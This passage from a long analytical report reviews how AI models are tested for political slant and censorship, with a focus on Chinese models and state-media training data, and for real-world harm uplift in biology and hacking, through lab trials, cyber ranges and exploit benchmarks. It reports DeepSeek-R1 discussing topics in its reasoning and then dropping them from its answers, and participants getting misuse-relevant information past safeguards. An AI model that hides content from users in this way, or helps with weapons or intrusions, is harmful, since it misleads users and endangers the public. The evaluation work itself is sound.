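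Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives the rates for V3.1, the newest of the three DeepSeek models in the evaluation. It aligned with misleading talking points 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2 to 3% for the American models. V3.1's rate was therefore four to six times that of the American models in Chinese, but only about twice as high in English. The headline figure, that DeepSeek models echoed "four times as many" narratives, combines the company's models and doesn't show the difference between languages or how low V3.1's rates were, even in Chinese.

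With 190 questions, the 95% margin of error around a rate of 5% is roughly ±3 points, so chance might explain why V3.1 had a higher rate than the American models in English. Its 12% rate in Chinese, with a margin of about ±5 points, is much harder to explain by chance. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, so filters on the company's own service can't have produced the Chinese result.

In December 2025, CAISI published scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on an expanded set with more questions and flags. Kimi matched about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI warns that these scores are not directly comparable with those in the DeepSeek report, so some or all of the difference between Kimi's 26% and V3.1's 12% could come from the new questions. Comparisons within the expanded set are safer, and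 on that set Kimi's score in Chinese was about the same as that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

CAISI calls these scores censorship rates, but they count what a model repeats, so under the published definition a model that refused every question would score zero. The scores also depend heavily on how the grader treats an answer that reports Beijing's position and then the objections to it. A strict grader could count the first half as alignment with Beijing, while a lenient one would consider the whole answer balanced.

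At least one of the centre's later reports omits political answers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model released in June 2026. It has chapters on general and cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards, but it lists no political benchmark. The report therefore cannot be used to compare GLM-5.2 with Kimi on this scale.

### What DeepSeek-R1 leaves out

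Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for missing content instead of official phrases. They used DeepSeek-R1 because it writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could compare the reasoning with the answer. Their 646 topics came from China Digital Times, which archives material censored in China, and each topic was linked to at least one article that the authorities had suppressed. In February and March 2025, the researchers used DeepSeek's own API to ask R1, in Mandarin, to comment on each topic as a social issue in China.

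Only twelve topics (1.9%) produced no answer at all. Four returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight returned an empty reply. For another 72 topics (11.1%), the reasoning mentioned the topic's key words but the final answer used none of them. The legal system, politics and history had the highest rates of suppression, while technology and the environment had none.

A stock refusal that suggested another topic would also contain none of the key words, so the 72 cases may mix refusals with off-topic answers. Either way, the reasoning shows that the model addressed the topic before dropping it, which is an advantage over CAISI's design.

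The control group is less convincing. It had only 20 topics, none about China, and R1 suppressed none of them. If the true suppression rate for those topics were also 11%, a sample of 20 would still show no suppression about 9% of the time. But the 20 included internet censorship in Iran and the riot at the US Capitol, and R1 answered on both, which suggests it doesn't avoid every political subject.

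Qiu and colleagues also fed R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated the output as the answer R1 should have given. Compared with V3's versions, R1's real answers used words such as "government" and "law" less often and "innovation" and "enhance" more often. The researchers see "innovation" and "enhance" as traces of propaganda because both are among the 500 most frequent words in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. This is weak evidence, since many of a newspaper's 500 most common words are ordinary vocabulary. V3 may also have reviewed the reasoning as a piece of writing instead of answering the original question, which would explain why "suggestion", "improve" and "objective" were among the words that often appeared only in its versions. The 72 dropped topics are much stronger evidence than these word counts.

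A model may refuse a prompt for reasons other than politics, such as abuse or a call to violence in the prompt. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tries to separate political refusals from other refusals with 3,600 prompts, half of them based on censored tweets. A language model extracts the topics of each prompt, and the researchers then ask the model under test only whether it can answer questions about those topics. They count a refusal of this harmless question as censorship. This neatly removes the offensive wording, but a model could agree to discuss a topic and then refuse a user's actual question about it.

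### False claims and European audits

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false stories, tests whether chatbots repeat particular falsehoods. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) describes the company's test of five Chinese chatbots: Baidu's Ernie, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao. The test used ten false claims that pro-China sources had spread between January and July 2025, including that Taiwan's president held a mainland Chinese identity card and that the United States had cut ties with Taiwan.

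| Response | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 40% | 42% |
| Gave no answer | 20% | 24.67% |
| Debunked the claim | 40% | 33.33% |
| Fail rate (repeated or no answer) | 60% | 66.67% |

These percentages fit 150 answers in each language, which would mean three prompts for each claim and chatbot. The two fail rates would then differ by ten answers. Because all the answers are about the same ten claims, one unusual claim could shift a rate by up to ten percentage points.

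NewsGuard's fail rate counts both false claims and non-answers, which CAISI's score treats very differently. In English, a third of the failures were non-answers, which mislead users much less than confident falsehoods do. A company could lower its CAISI score just by making its chatbot say less about Taiwan, but the chatbot would have to say more to improve its NewsGuard result.

NewsGuard's comparison with Western chatbots is weak because it tested only two of the ten claims on ten Western products. All ten products debunked the identity card story, and nine gave both sides of a dispute over a reef in the South China Sea. The tenth, Meta's chatbot, repeated the false claim that China had seized the reef. Two claims are too few to produce a Western fail rate that can be compared with the Chinese rate of 60%.

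The identity card question also shows where a factual test runs into a political dispute. None of the five Chinese chatbots claimed that the president had the card. Four replied that Taiwan is part of China, and one returned an error message. The replies don't answer the question, and NewsGuard is right not to treat them as debunking. But a fact-checker can't settle the dispute over Taiwan's sovereignty the way she can settle who holds an identity card. Lin and Sadeghi report separately that about half the answers in each language advanced China's official position, whether or not they repeated the false claim. That figure is closer to what CAISI measures.

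Later European studies have examined whether the controls survive when other companies build on Chinese models. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that such developers struggled to remove "information guidance", the Party's policy of steering public opinion by shaping what people see as well as deleting content. According to StopFake, which summarizes several European audits, Swedish-funded researchers tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and some building on Chinese models, and found none completely free of this guidance. They found traces in languages including English, Russian, Hindi and Thai. An Estonian report found that DeepSeek gave polished, official-sounding assurances when asked about the safety of Chinese technology.

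A model that gives one slanted answer in a thousand would fail the "completely free" criterion, as would a model that recites the official line every time. The finding that no model passed is useful to a European company that plans to build on a Chinese model and assumes a little retraining will make it neutral, but it doesn't show how often the company's customers would see slanted answers.

*Controlling information in the age of AI* compares DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen using more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. DeepSeek refused most often, and did so clearly and directly. Ernie and Qwen wrote longer answers that were sometimes completely misleading. Counting refusals would rank DeepSeek as the most censored, but users can at least see when it refuses. The answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin.

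NewsGuard also found little difference between languages, whereas Kimi's score in CAISI's test was almost four times as high in Chinese as in English. One likely reason is that these two audits used hosted services, whose added instructions and filters may apply in every language, while CAISI ran only the model weights. The questions also differed, so this explanation is a guess until someone tests the hosted and weights-only versions of a model with the same questions.

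### Stances on China and the United States

All these tests look for one government's influence. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) introduces a set that can also find slant in the other direction. The researchers collected about 13,400 news articles and picked 30 issues about China from American outlets and 30 about the United States from Chinese outlets. They put each of the 60 issues into 100 everyday writing requests, such as a letter to one's boss or the plot of a novel, with three framings and in two languages. They gave the resulting 36,000 prompts to two American and two Chinese models.

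Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each text on a five-point scale from entirely favourable to entirely unfavourable, with a sixth label for refusals. The table shows the share of favourable texts minus the share of unfavourable ones, calculated from Lim and Röttger's published percentages.

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
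|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama-3.3 (US) | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen-3 (China) | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

In English, all four models, including the two from China, wrote more unfavourably than favourably about the Chinese issues. In Chinese, only Llama did. In both languages, the American models leaned favourable on American issues and the Chinese models leaned unfavourable. Over the whole set, changing the language shifted the answers slightly more than changing the model's country of origin.

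On Chinese issues, DeepSeek's refusal rate rose from 0.5% in English to 3.7% in Chinese, and Qwen's rose from 1.7% to 5.3%, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 1.4% to 0.9%.

A negative number in this table does not prove bias, because an accurate text on some issues may well be unfavourable. The issues about China, for example, include the treatment of Uyghurs, cyber-espionage and the fentanyl trade. Each country's list came from the other country's press, which tends to cover a rival's failings. "Favourable" can also mislead, because the American list includes the strengthening of ties between China and Russia against the United States, and a favourable text about that is hardly pro-American. Differences between models on the same issue are more informative than any model's distance from zero.

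A grader's own leanings can affect its ratings. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high and uses GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to rate the answers for Chinese propaganda and hostility to the United States. A human annotator checked only some of the ratings. If GPT-4o and o3-mini-high have similar leanings, GPT-4o will flag less in o3-mini-high's answers. Lim and Röttger reduced this risk by using a grader from a company whose models they were not testing. They also compared the grader with human labels on 500 responses, and it did better than the five other candidates.

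### Filters, tuning and training data

An official-sounding answer can arise in at least three ways. The company's service may block or replace text before it reaches the user. The developer may have tuned the model to answer that way. Or the model may have learned the official account from its training text without the company intending it. The distinction matters for policy because a regulator can order a company to change its filter or tuning, but nobody can easily remove the material a state has published from the internet.

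In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues use six studies to argue that this influence comes through training data. They first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from the web, for long passages shared with two collections of Chinese state-coordinated media. One collection held 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and the other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's thought.

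More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. That is about 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24% depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

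Companies don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested commercial models indirectly. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media and asked it to continue. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. The models had therefore probably seen such text in training.

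The third study comes closest to testing cause and effect. The researchers gave Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese in its training, extra training on one of three sources: scripted news, other state-controlled news about similar events, or general Chinese web text. All three made its answers in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government, with scripted news having the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on scripted news answered no and cited the "people's democracy".

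This experiment gave a small model a concentrated dose of propaganda, whereas propaganda makes up a small share of the huge mixture used to train ChatGPT. The experiment therefore shows that the mechanism can work, but not how large its effect is in ChatGPT. Two further studies found that commercial models answered questions about Chinese politics more favourably in Chinese than in English, both with the researchers' own prompts and with real users' questions. The last study covered 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within that country. It found a correlation between tighter control of the media and more favourable portrayals of governments in the country's language. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, and they base their argument on the agreement between all six.

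A large gap between a Chinese model's answers in English and Chinese is poor evidence that its developer tuned it to favor the Chinese government. Lim and Röttger's figures support this. Between English and Chinese, GPT-4o-mini's balance on Chinese issues rose by 35.6 points, nearly as much as DeepSeek's 41.2, and OpenAI is unlikely to have tuned its model for that purpose.

Training data can't explain everything, though. In CAISI's first test, V3.1's Chinese answers matched far more talking points than the American models' did, although all the models presumably learned from much of the same Chinese web. Changes between versions also point to decisions by the developer. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai indicating that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled version DeepSeek had released up to then. The model answered sensitive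 questions with template passages like those in state media. The Chinese internet can't have changed enough in the four months since the original R1 to explain the stricter control, although DeepSeek may have trained on different parts of it.

Other evidence points to filters. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far a model's answers deviate from those of a group of other models, which requires no answer key. On 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics, DeepSeek-R1 deviated significantly, but a copy hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. On 100 questions about American politics, both versions stayed close to the group. If R1's weights alone caused the deviation, Amazon's copy should have shown it too, unless Amazon had altered the model or its instructions. Most of the comparison models were Western, and the researchers acknowledge that a group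 of Chinese models could give different results.

That finding seems to conflict with CAISI's, which came from weights run without DeepSeek's service. The two tests used different questions and measures, and they could both be right if the weights have a modest slant and the service adds more. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) supports the idea that the weights have a slant. It reports an internal pattern, found in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, that it calls a Chinese government alignment feature. The researchers made the pattern stronger or weaker while the models answered 30 neutrally worded questions, and had a Claude model rate the results. A pattern inside the model can't come from a website's filter, but it could come from either tuning or training data, since both change the weights.

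### American rules on neutral models

The United States also has political requirements for the language models that its federal agencies buy. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it should be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", which the order says include diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

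Under guidance the White House budget office issued in December 2025, agencies put the principles into their contracts and ask vendors for documents such as acceptable-use policies and descriptions of the model. The guidance includes no question bank or pass mark, so two agencies could reach different conclusions about the same model.

In both the order and the Chinese rules, a government names ideas that it doesn't want models to promote. A neutral rule would not need to single out one side's ideas. The consequences are much milder under the order. A company that breaks the American principles can lose a federal contract but still sell its chatbot to everyone else, whereas a Chinese company that fails its filing can't offer the service to the public at all. The order could still affect what the public gets, since a developer may prefer to adjust one model for all its customers rather than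 maintain a separate version for the government.

The concern behind the order has some basis. Lim and Röttger recall that in 2023 users found that ChatGPT would write poems praising Joe Biden but not Donald Trump. Waight and colleagues mention that Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people after users publicized historically inaccurate ones, and that xAI acknowledged a change that had steered its chatbot Grok towards a particular political topic. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) scored six models for partisanship. DeepSeek-R1 stood out with the highest score, while the two other DeepSeek models and the three American models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, all scored between 0.208 and 0.262.

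An agency enforcing the order could use Lim and Röttger's set to measure GPT-4o-mini's favourable lean on American issues. But the ban on partisan judgements covers those that a developer encodes intentionally, and Waight and colleagues' work suggests that the lean might come from the text the model learned from. If so, the agency would have to rely on the truth-seeking principle, which depends on whether the answers are true, regardless of what the developer intended.

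### Accuracy, censorship or loyalty

To show how much the designs' results differ, the table applies each set of rules to the three replies to the 1989 question from the start of this section. It assumes that the second reply contains a claim that NewsGuard has listed as false.

| Reply | Chinese content test | CAISI's score | NewsGuard | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the killings | Can fail | Good | Passes | No suppression |
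| Repeats the official account | Probably passes | Bad | Fails | No suppression if it uses the topic's key words |
| Declines to answer | Passes | Good | Fails | Suppression |

The CAISI and NewsGuard sets can both plausibly be said to measure accuracy. NIST describes the narratives in CAISI's set as inaccurate and misleading, and most of NewsGuard's ten claims can be checked against public records. A student who asks about Taiwan's president is worse off for being misled, whichever government spread the false claim. But both sets test only false claims spread by Beijing, so a model that contradicted Beijing every time, even when Beijing was right, would score very well.

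What Qiu and colleagues found is best described as censorship. Their strongest evidence is that R1 discussed a topic in its reasoning but left it out of its answer, which is hard to explain by ignorance. This argument applies only to the dropped and blocked topics, since a fluent official account may reflect what the model learned rather than something it withheld.

One argument for reading the tests as measures of loyalty is based on the instructions behind them. The Chinese standard puts socialist core values first among its risk groups. The American AI Action Plan, as Lin and Sadeghi quote it, calls for evaluations of Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Neither instruction calls for a general test of whether a model's political answers are true. A defender of CAISI could reply that a government has good reason to look for a rival's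 influence in software its citizens use, just as it looks for spies from particular countries. That is a sound reason to run the test, but the result then measures foreign influence, and a low score does not guarantee accurate answers.

CAISI's question set penalizes agreement with the Chinese government but doesn't require agreement with the American one, so the loyalty reading goes too far if it treats the two governments' tests as equivalent. An American model can criticize Washington and still score well with CAISI, whereas a Chinese model that criticized the Party in the same way could fail China's content test. To measure accuracy, CAISI would have to add false claims that favour the United States and its allies, along with true claims that Beijing makes, so that a model could no longer do well just by disagreeing with China.

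## Tests of whether a model increases real-world harm

Instructions for making a weapon cause harm only if someone follows them and succeeds, unlike a slanted answer about Taiwan, which causes harm as soon as someone believes it. Testers can't run a real attack to see how much a model would help, so they use substitutes. The table lists these from the furthest from actual harm to the closest.

| Method | What testers measure | What else must hold before anyone comes to harm |
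|---|---|---|
| Expert-knowledge questions | Whether the model answers specialist questions correctly | A user asks the right questions, recognizes good answers, has the practical skill to use them, obtains the materials and avoids detection |
| Simulated tasks | Whether the model completes a realistic task in an artificial setting | Real targets have similar weaknesses, defenders fail to stop the attack, and someone who can use the model wants to attack |
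| Trials with people | Whether people do better with the model than without it | The stand-in task resembles the real one, attackers resemble the volunteers, and they also manage the steps that the trial left out |

### What a model knows

Biology has some of the hardest question sets. The Virology Capabilities Test covers problems that virologists run into in the laboratory. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do.

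A low score on such a test is more informative than a high one. A model that gets the virology wrong is unlikely to help a novice carry out the work, so AI companies could once cite scores below those of experts as evidence that the risk was small. Leading models now outscore experts on most of these sets, and METR concludes that the scores alone are no longer enough to assess the risk. High scores don't establish that the risk is large, because the experts who write the questions know what to ask and use the right technical terms. A novice may ask the wrong question, miss a mistake in the answer, or understand the answer but contaminate the sample.

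Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested part of this chain by having people answer the questions with or without help from models. The 57 novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between using several leading models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, each worked under only one of these conditions.

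Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, although the experts worked without models and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards.

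The models often scored higher on their own than the novices who used them. On those tasks, participants could have done better by copying the model's answer, so the fourfold gain may mostly reflect the models' knowledge rather than skills the participants learned. The result is good evidence that novices can get expert-level answers from a chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they could act on those answers, because every task ended with an answer on a screen.

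### Simulated break-ins

Hacking takes place on computers, so a model can carry out the whole task in a copy of a real environment, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's manual skill. A score on such a test is therefore more direct evidence of the harm a model could do than a score on a biology quiz is.

"The Last Ones" is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and tries to steal data from a protected internal database. Experts built a 32-step path to the database, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the steps as grouped into nine milestones. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the whole path.

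*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests a narrower skill, turning known software flaws into working attacks. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a description and the official repair, and must attack V8 with all its normal defences switched on. Earlier sets often counted a crash as success, but *ExploitBench* records 16 stages, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice, which gives the attacker control of the program. Fixed programs check each stage, so no language model has to judge whether an attack worked.

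In Lee and Brumley's first results, from May 2026, the eight publicly available models routinely caused crashes but rarely got much further. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the only one of the eight to gain full control, and it did so on one flaw, only when they ran it through OpenAI's own software. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not public, gained full control on 18 of the 41 flaws.

Two months later, the British and American institutes ran both tests on Kimi K3, a new model from Moonshot AI, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On The Last Ones, Kimi reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, the previous month's best open-weight model. Kimi completed the path in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven out of ten.

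If Kimi's average covers the same ten attempts, the other nine ended at around step 15 on average. An attacker who stops there hasn't reached the database, but an intruder halfway through a company's network is already a serious problem. Ten attempts is also a small sample, and one success is consistent with a true completion rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

On ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 flaws in V8, Kimi scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi's entire score came from stages before full control, which it never gained, while the most capable models gained it on about 20 of the 41 flaws. If these flaws are typical of others like them, Kimi's true rate of gaining full control could still be as high as about 9%.

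UK AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards of the American models whose weights are private, as testers often do in capability tests. The public versions have these safeguards on, so an ordinary criminal can't simply use the models that reached step 28.5. Kimi's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot planned to release its weights within days. Kimi, though weaker, could therefore add more to real crime than the American models, depending on how well their safeguards hold up, which this assessment didn't test.

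The Last Ones also favours the attacker. Its network has no active defenders, the model is not penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure there was a way in. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that Kimi can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business systems once someone has given it access and told it to attack.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers on several other simulated networks, with and without AI defenders. The attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time without defenders and 0–55% of the time with them. In a military scenario with 15 machines, a defender based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of every machine. In a business scenario, it tripled the time the attacker needed, but the attacker still got into some machines. A score from an undefended network therefore probably overstates the danger to a well-run bank,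 though it may be about right for a dental practice where nobody checks security alerts at night.

ExploitBench is an imperfect measure of harm for a different reason. It tests models on browser flaws that have already been fixed, so an attack on one of them works only against people who haven't updated their browser. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can find flaws nobody knows about, which is a separate skill.

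### A trial in a physical laboratory

Before 2026, most published trials with people only had them write a plan. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers as of July 2025 and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Groups that small can reveal only a very large difference, and a plan that a grader rates highly may still fail in a laboratory.

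*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. All of them received four hours of training in using language models, and the researchers then randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search engines.

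The participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the work, and they had to choose their own materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers had registered completion of the three core tasks as their main outcome in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the study and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

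Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, and the model group would have been ahead if two more of its members had finished.

With only nine completions, the trial can rule out a large effect but not a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, while a separate panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The 95% interval for the observed difference runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points, so a gain of 15 or 20 points is very unlikely, but a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% fits within the interval. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The lack of a significant difference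 therefore doesn't show that models provide no uplift, which is especially important for a danger where a doubling would matter a great deal.

Results on the individual tasks suggest that the models may have helped a little. In cell culture (keeping living cells healthy over several rounds of growth), 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and the model group finished about six days earlier. The model group also had a higher success rate than the other group at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

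Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It allows for differences in task difficulty and in people's skill, but assumes that AI's effect on one task is evidence about its effect on the others. They estimate that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that the effect is positive is 85.5%.

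The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered result. The same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) for completing the whole core sequence, well below the near tripling you would get by cubing 1.42 for three tasks. The difference is probably in part because people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at the others.

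### Why the help didn't go further

The fourfold gain on computer tasks and the gain of perhaps 1.4-fold in the laboratory came from models of roughly the same generation. One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single language model, which makes sense if they needed to watch someone do the work. People who used the models more were also no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

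Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the chat records and laboratory notebooks of the group that had access to models. They focused on a part of one task that needed no manual skill, choosing the right DNA fragments from a list. The original analysis had credited 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials with the right choice, but many had ordered several fragments and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used the wrong fragments and another four used the wrong assembly method, so only 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

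Among those who chose the right fragments, about 21% succeeded at the bench on the original count and 41% on the new one. The second figure may overstate how many of the others would have succeeded with good advice, because people careful enough to choose the right fragments may also be more careful at the bench. Still, poor lab skills can hardly explain a failure that occurred before the experiment began. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models avoid several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. If they are right, the trial's result is already out of date in one important respect. Some of the researchers work at SecureBio, which earns part of its income from writing biological evaluations, but that is no reason to doubt their counts.

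Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that inexperience is a weak protection because the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial offers some support for this, since more than half of the people without AI taught themselves cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But completing one task is much easier than completing a sequence, and 144 of the 153 participants did not complete the core tasks, even with a free laboratory and eight weeks to practise.

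Automation could eventually make hands-on skill less important. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with breakdowns. Turner notes that the research neither shows that novices could do dangerous work there nor measures how much help they would get.

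No one seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Time and skilled staff are bigger obstacles than money. Four people worked on the 2025 trial for more than a year, and developers released four leading models while it was running. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million in government funding, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, and one of its two aims is to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. METR proposes a new trial about every six months, with quicker tests in between.

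### From the laboratory to an outbreak

Even if a trial had a clear result, researchers would still have to infer how a model affects several steps of a real attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some of the work and tested each task separately. A real attacker would have to set up the laboratory, connect the steps, and release something dangerous without getting caught. These omissions made the trial easier than an attack, but the volunteers also had limited hours and could not get help from anyone with experience, which made it harder. METR acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate a model's real-world effect.

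Forecasters have tried to quantify the missing steps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The smaller increase in outbreak risk is plausible because skill is only one of the things an attacker needs. But the estimate is a collection of opinions, and there have been too few such outbreaks to check it against.

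Using novices also limits what a trial can measure. Novices far outnumber trained biologists, but each has much more to learn. An expert who already knows how to do the work might need only one missing piece of advice, and a trial with undergraduates can't detect that kind of help. METR considers trials with expert teams essential but expects them to be much harder to run, because researchers would have to recruit the experts, decide what counts as success on a problem nobody has solved, and keep the results from being dangerous in themselves.

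### How companies turn results into decisions

Developers have days or weeks to decide whether to release a model, usually without a trial of the finished version. They compare the available evidence with thresholds they wrote beforehand.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, defines two levels of capability. In biology and chemistry, a model is "High" if it could give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, and "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, High covers models that remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-protected target. Critical includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and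 Critical models also need them during development.

Anthropic draws a similar line for chemical and biological weapons, between known weapons (CB-1) and new ones (CB-2). It treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. In June 2026 it reached the same conclusion about a stronger model, Mythos 5, but called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

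Deciding which of these levels a model has reached still requires judgement. The laboratory trial is relevant to High and CB-1 because it involves novices and known methods, but it provides very little evidence about Critical or CB-2. The Last Ones has no defenders, so completing it doesn't show that a model can attack a well-protected target. ExploitBench uses known flaws, so it can't show that a model has reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity. Neither company's definition contains a number like China's 90%, so two careful readers could see the same scores and place a model at different levels.

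Anthropic's wording for Opus 5 is also cautious, because to "treat" a model as having a capability is to act as if it had crossed the threshold, whether or not anyone has proved it. That decision is consistent with a trial that found no significant uplift from older models. A company that waited for statistical significance might learn of a real danger a year after release, but if it acted on every high quiz score, biologists would face refusals for ordinary work. METR recommends that companies think in advance about which trial results would require safeguards, and that they build those safeguards early, partly so that they can reduce mistaken refusals before the safeguards become essential.

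The hardest decisions are based on the least repeatable evidence. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that the later Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, and pointed out that the company depended on tests that need a lot of human work. The most recent automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026. Expert judgement is probably the best available way to decide whether a model could replace rare specialists, but outsiders can't rerun it as they can a set of questions.

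### Chinese tests of dangerous capabilities

Chinese researchers ask about uplift too, although the national standard doesn't cover it. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues describe the framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which sets two kinds of threshold. A "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for stronger protection and more oversight, and crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release. Under the framework, developers should also predict dangerous capabilities before training and keep monitoring after release.

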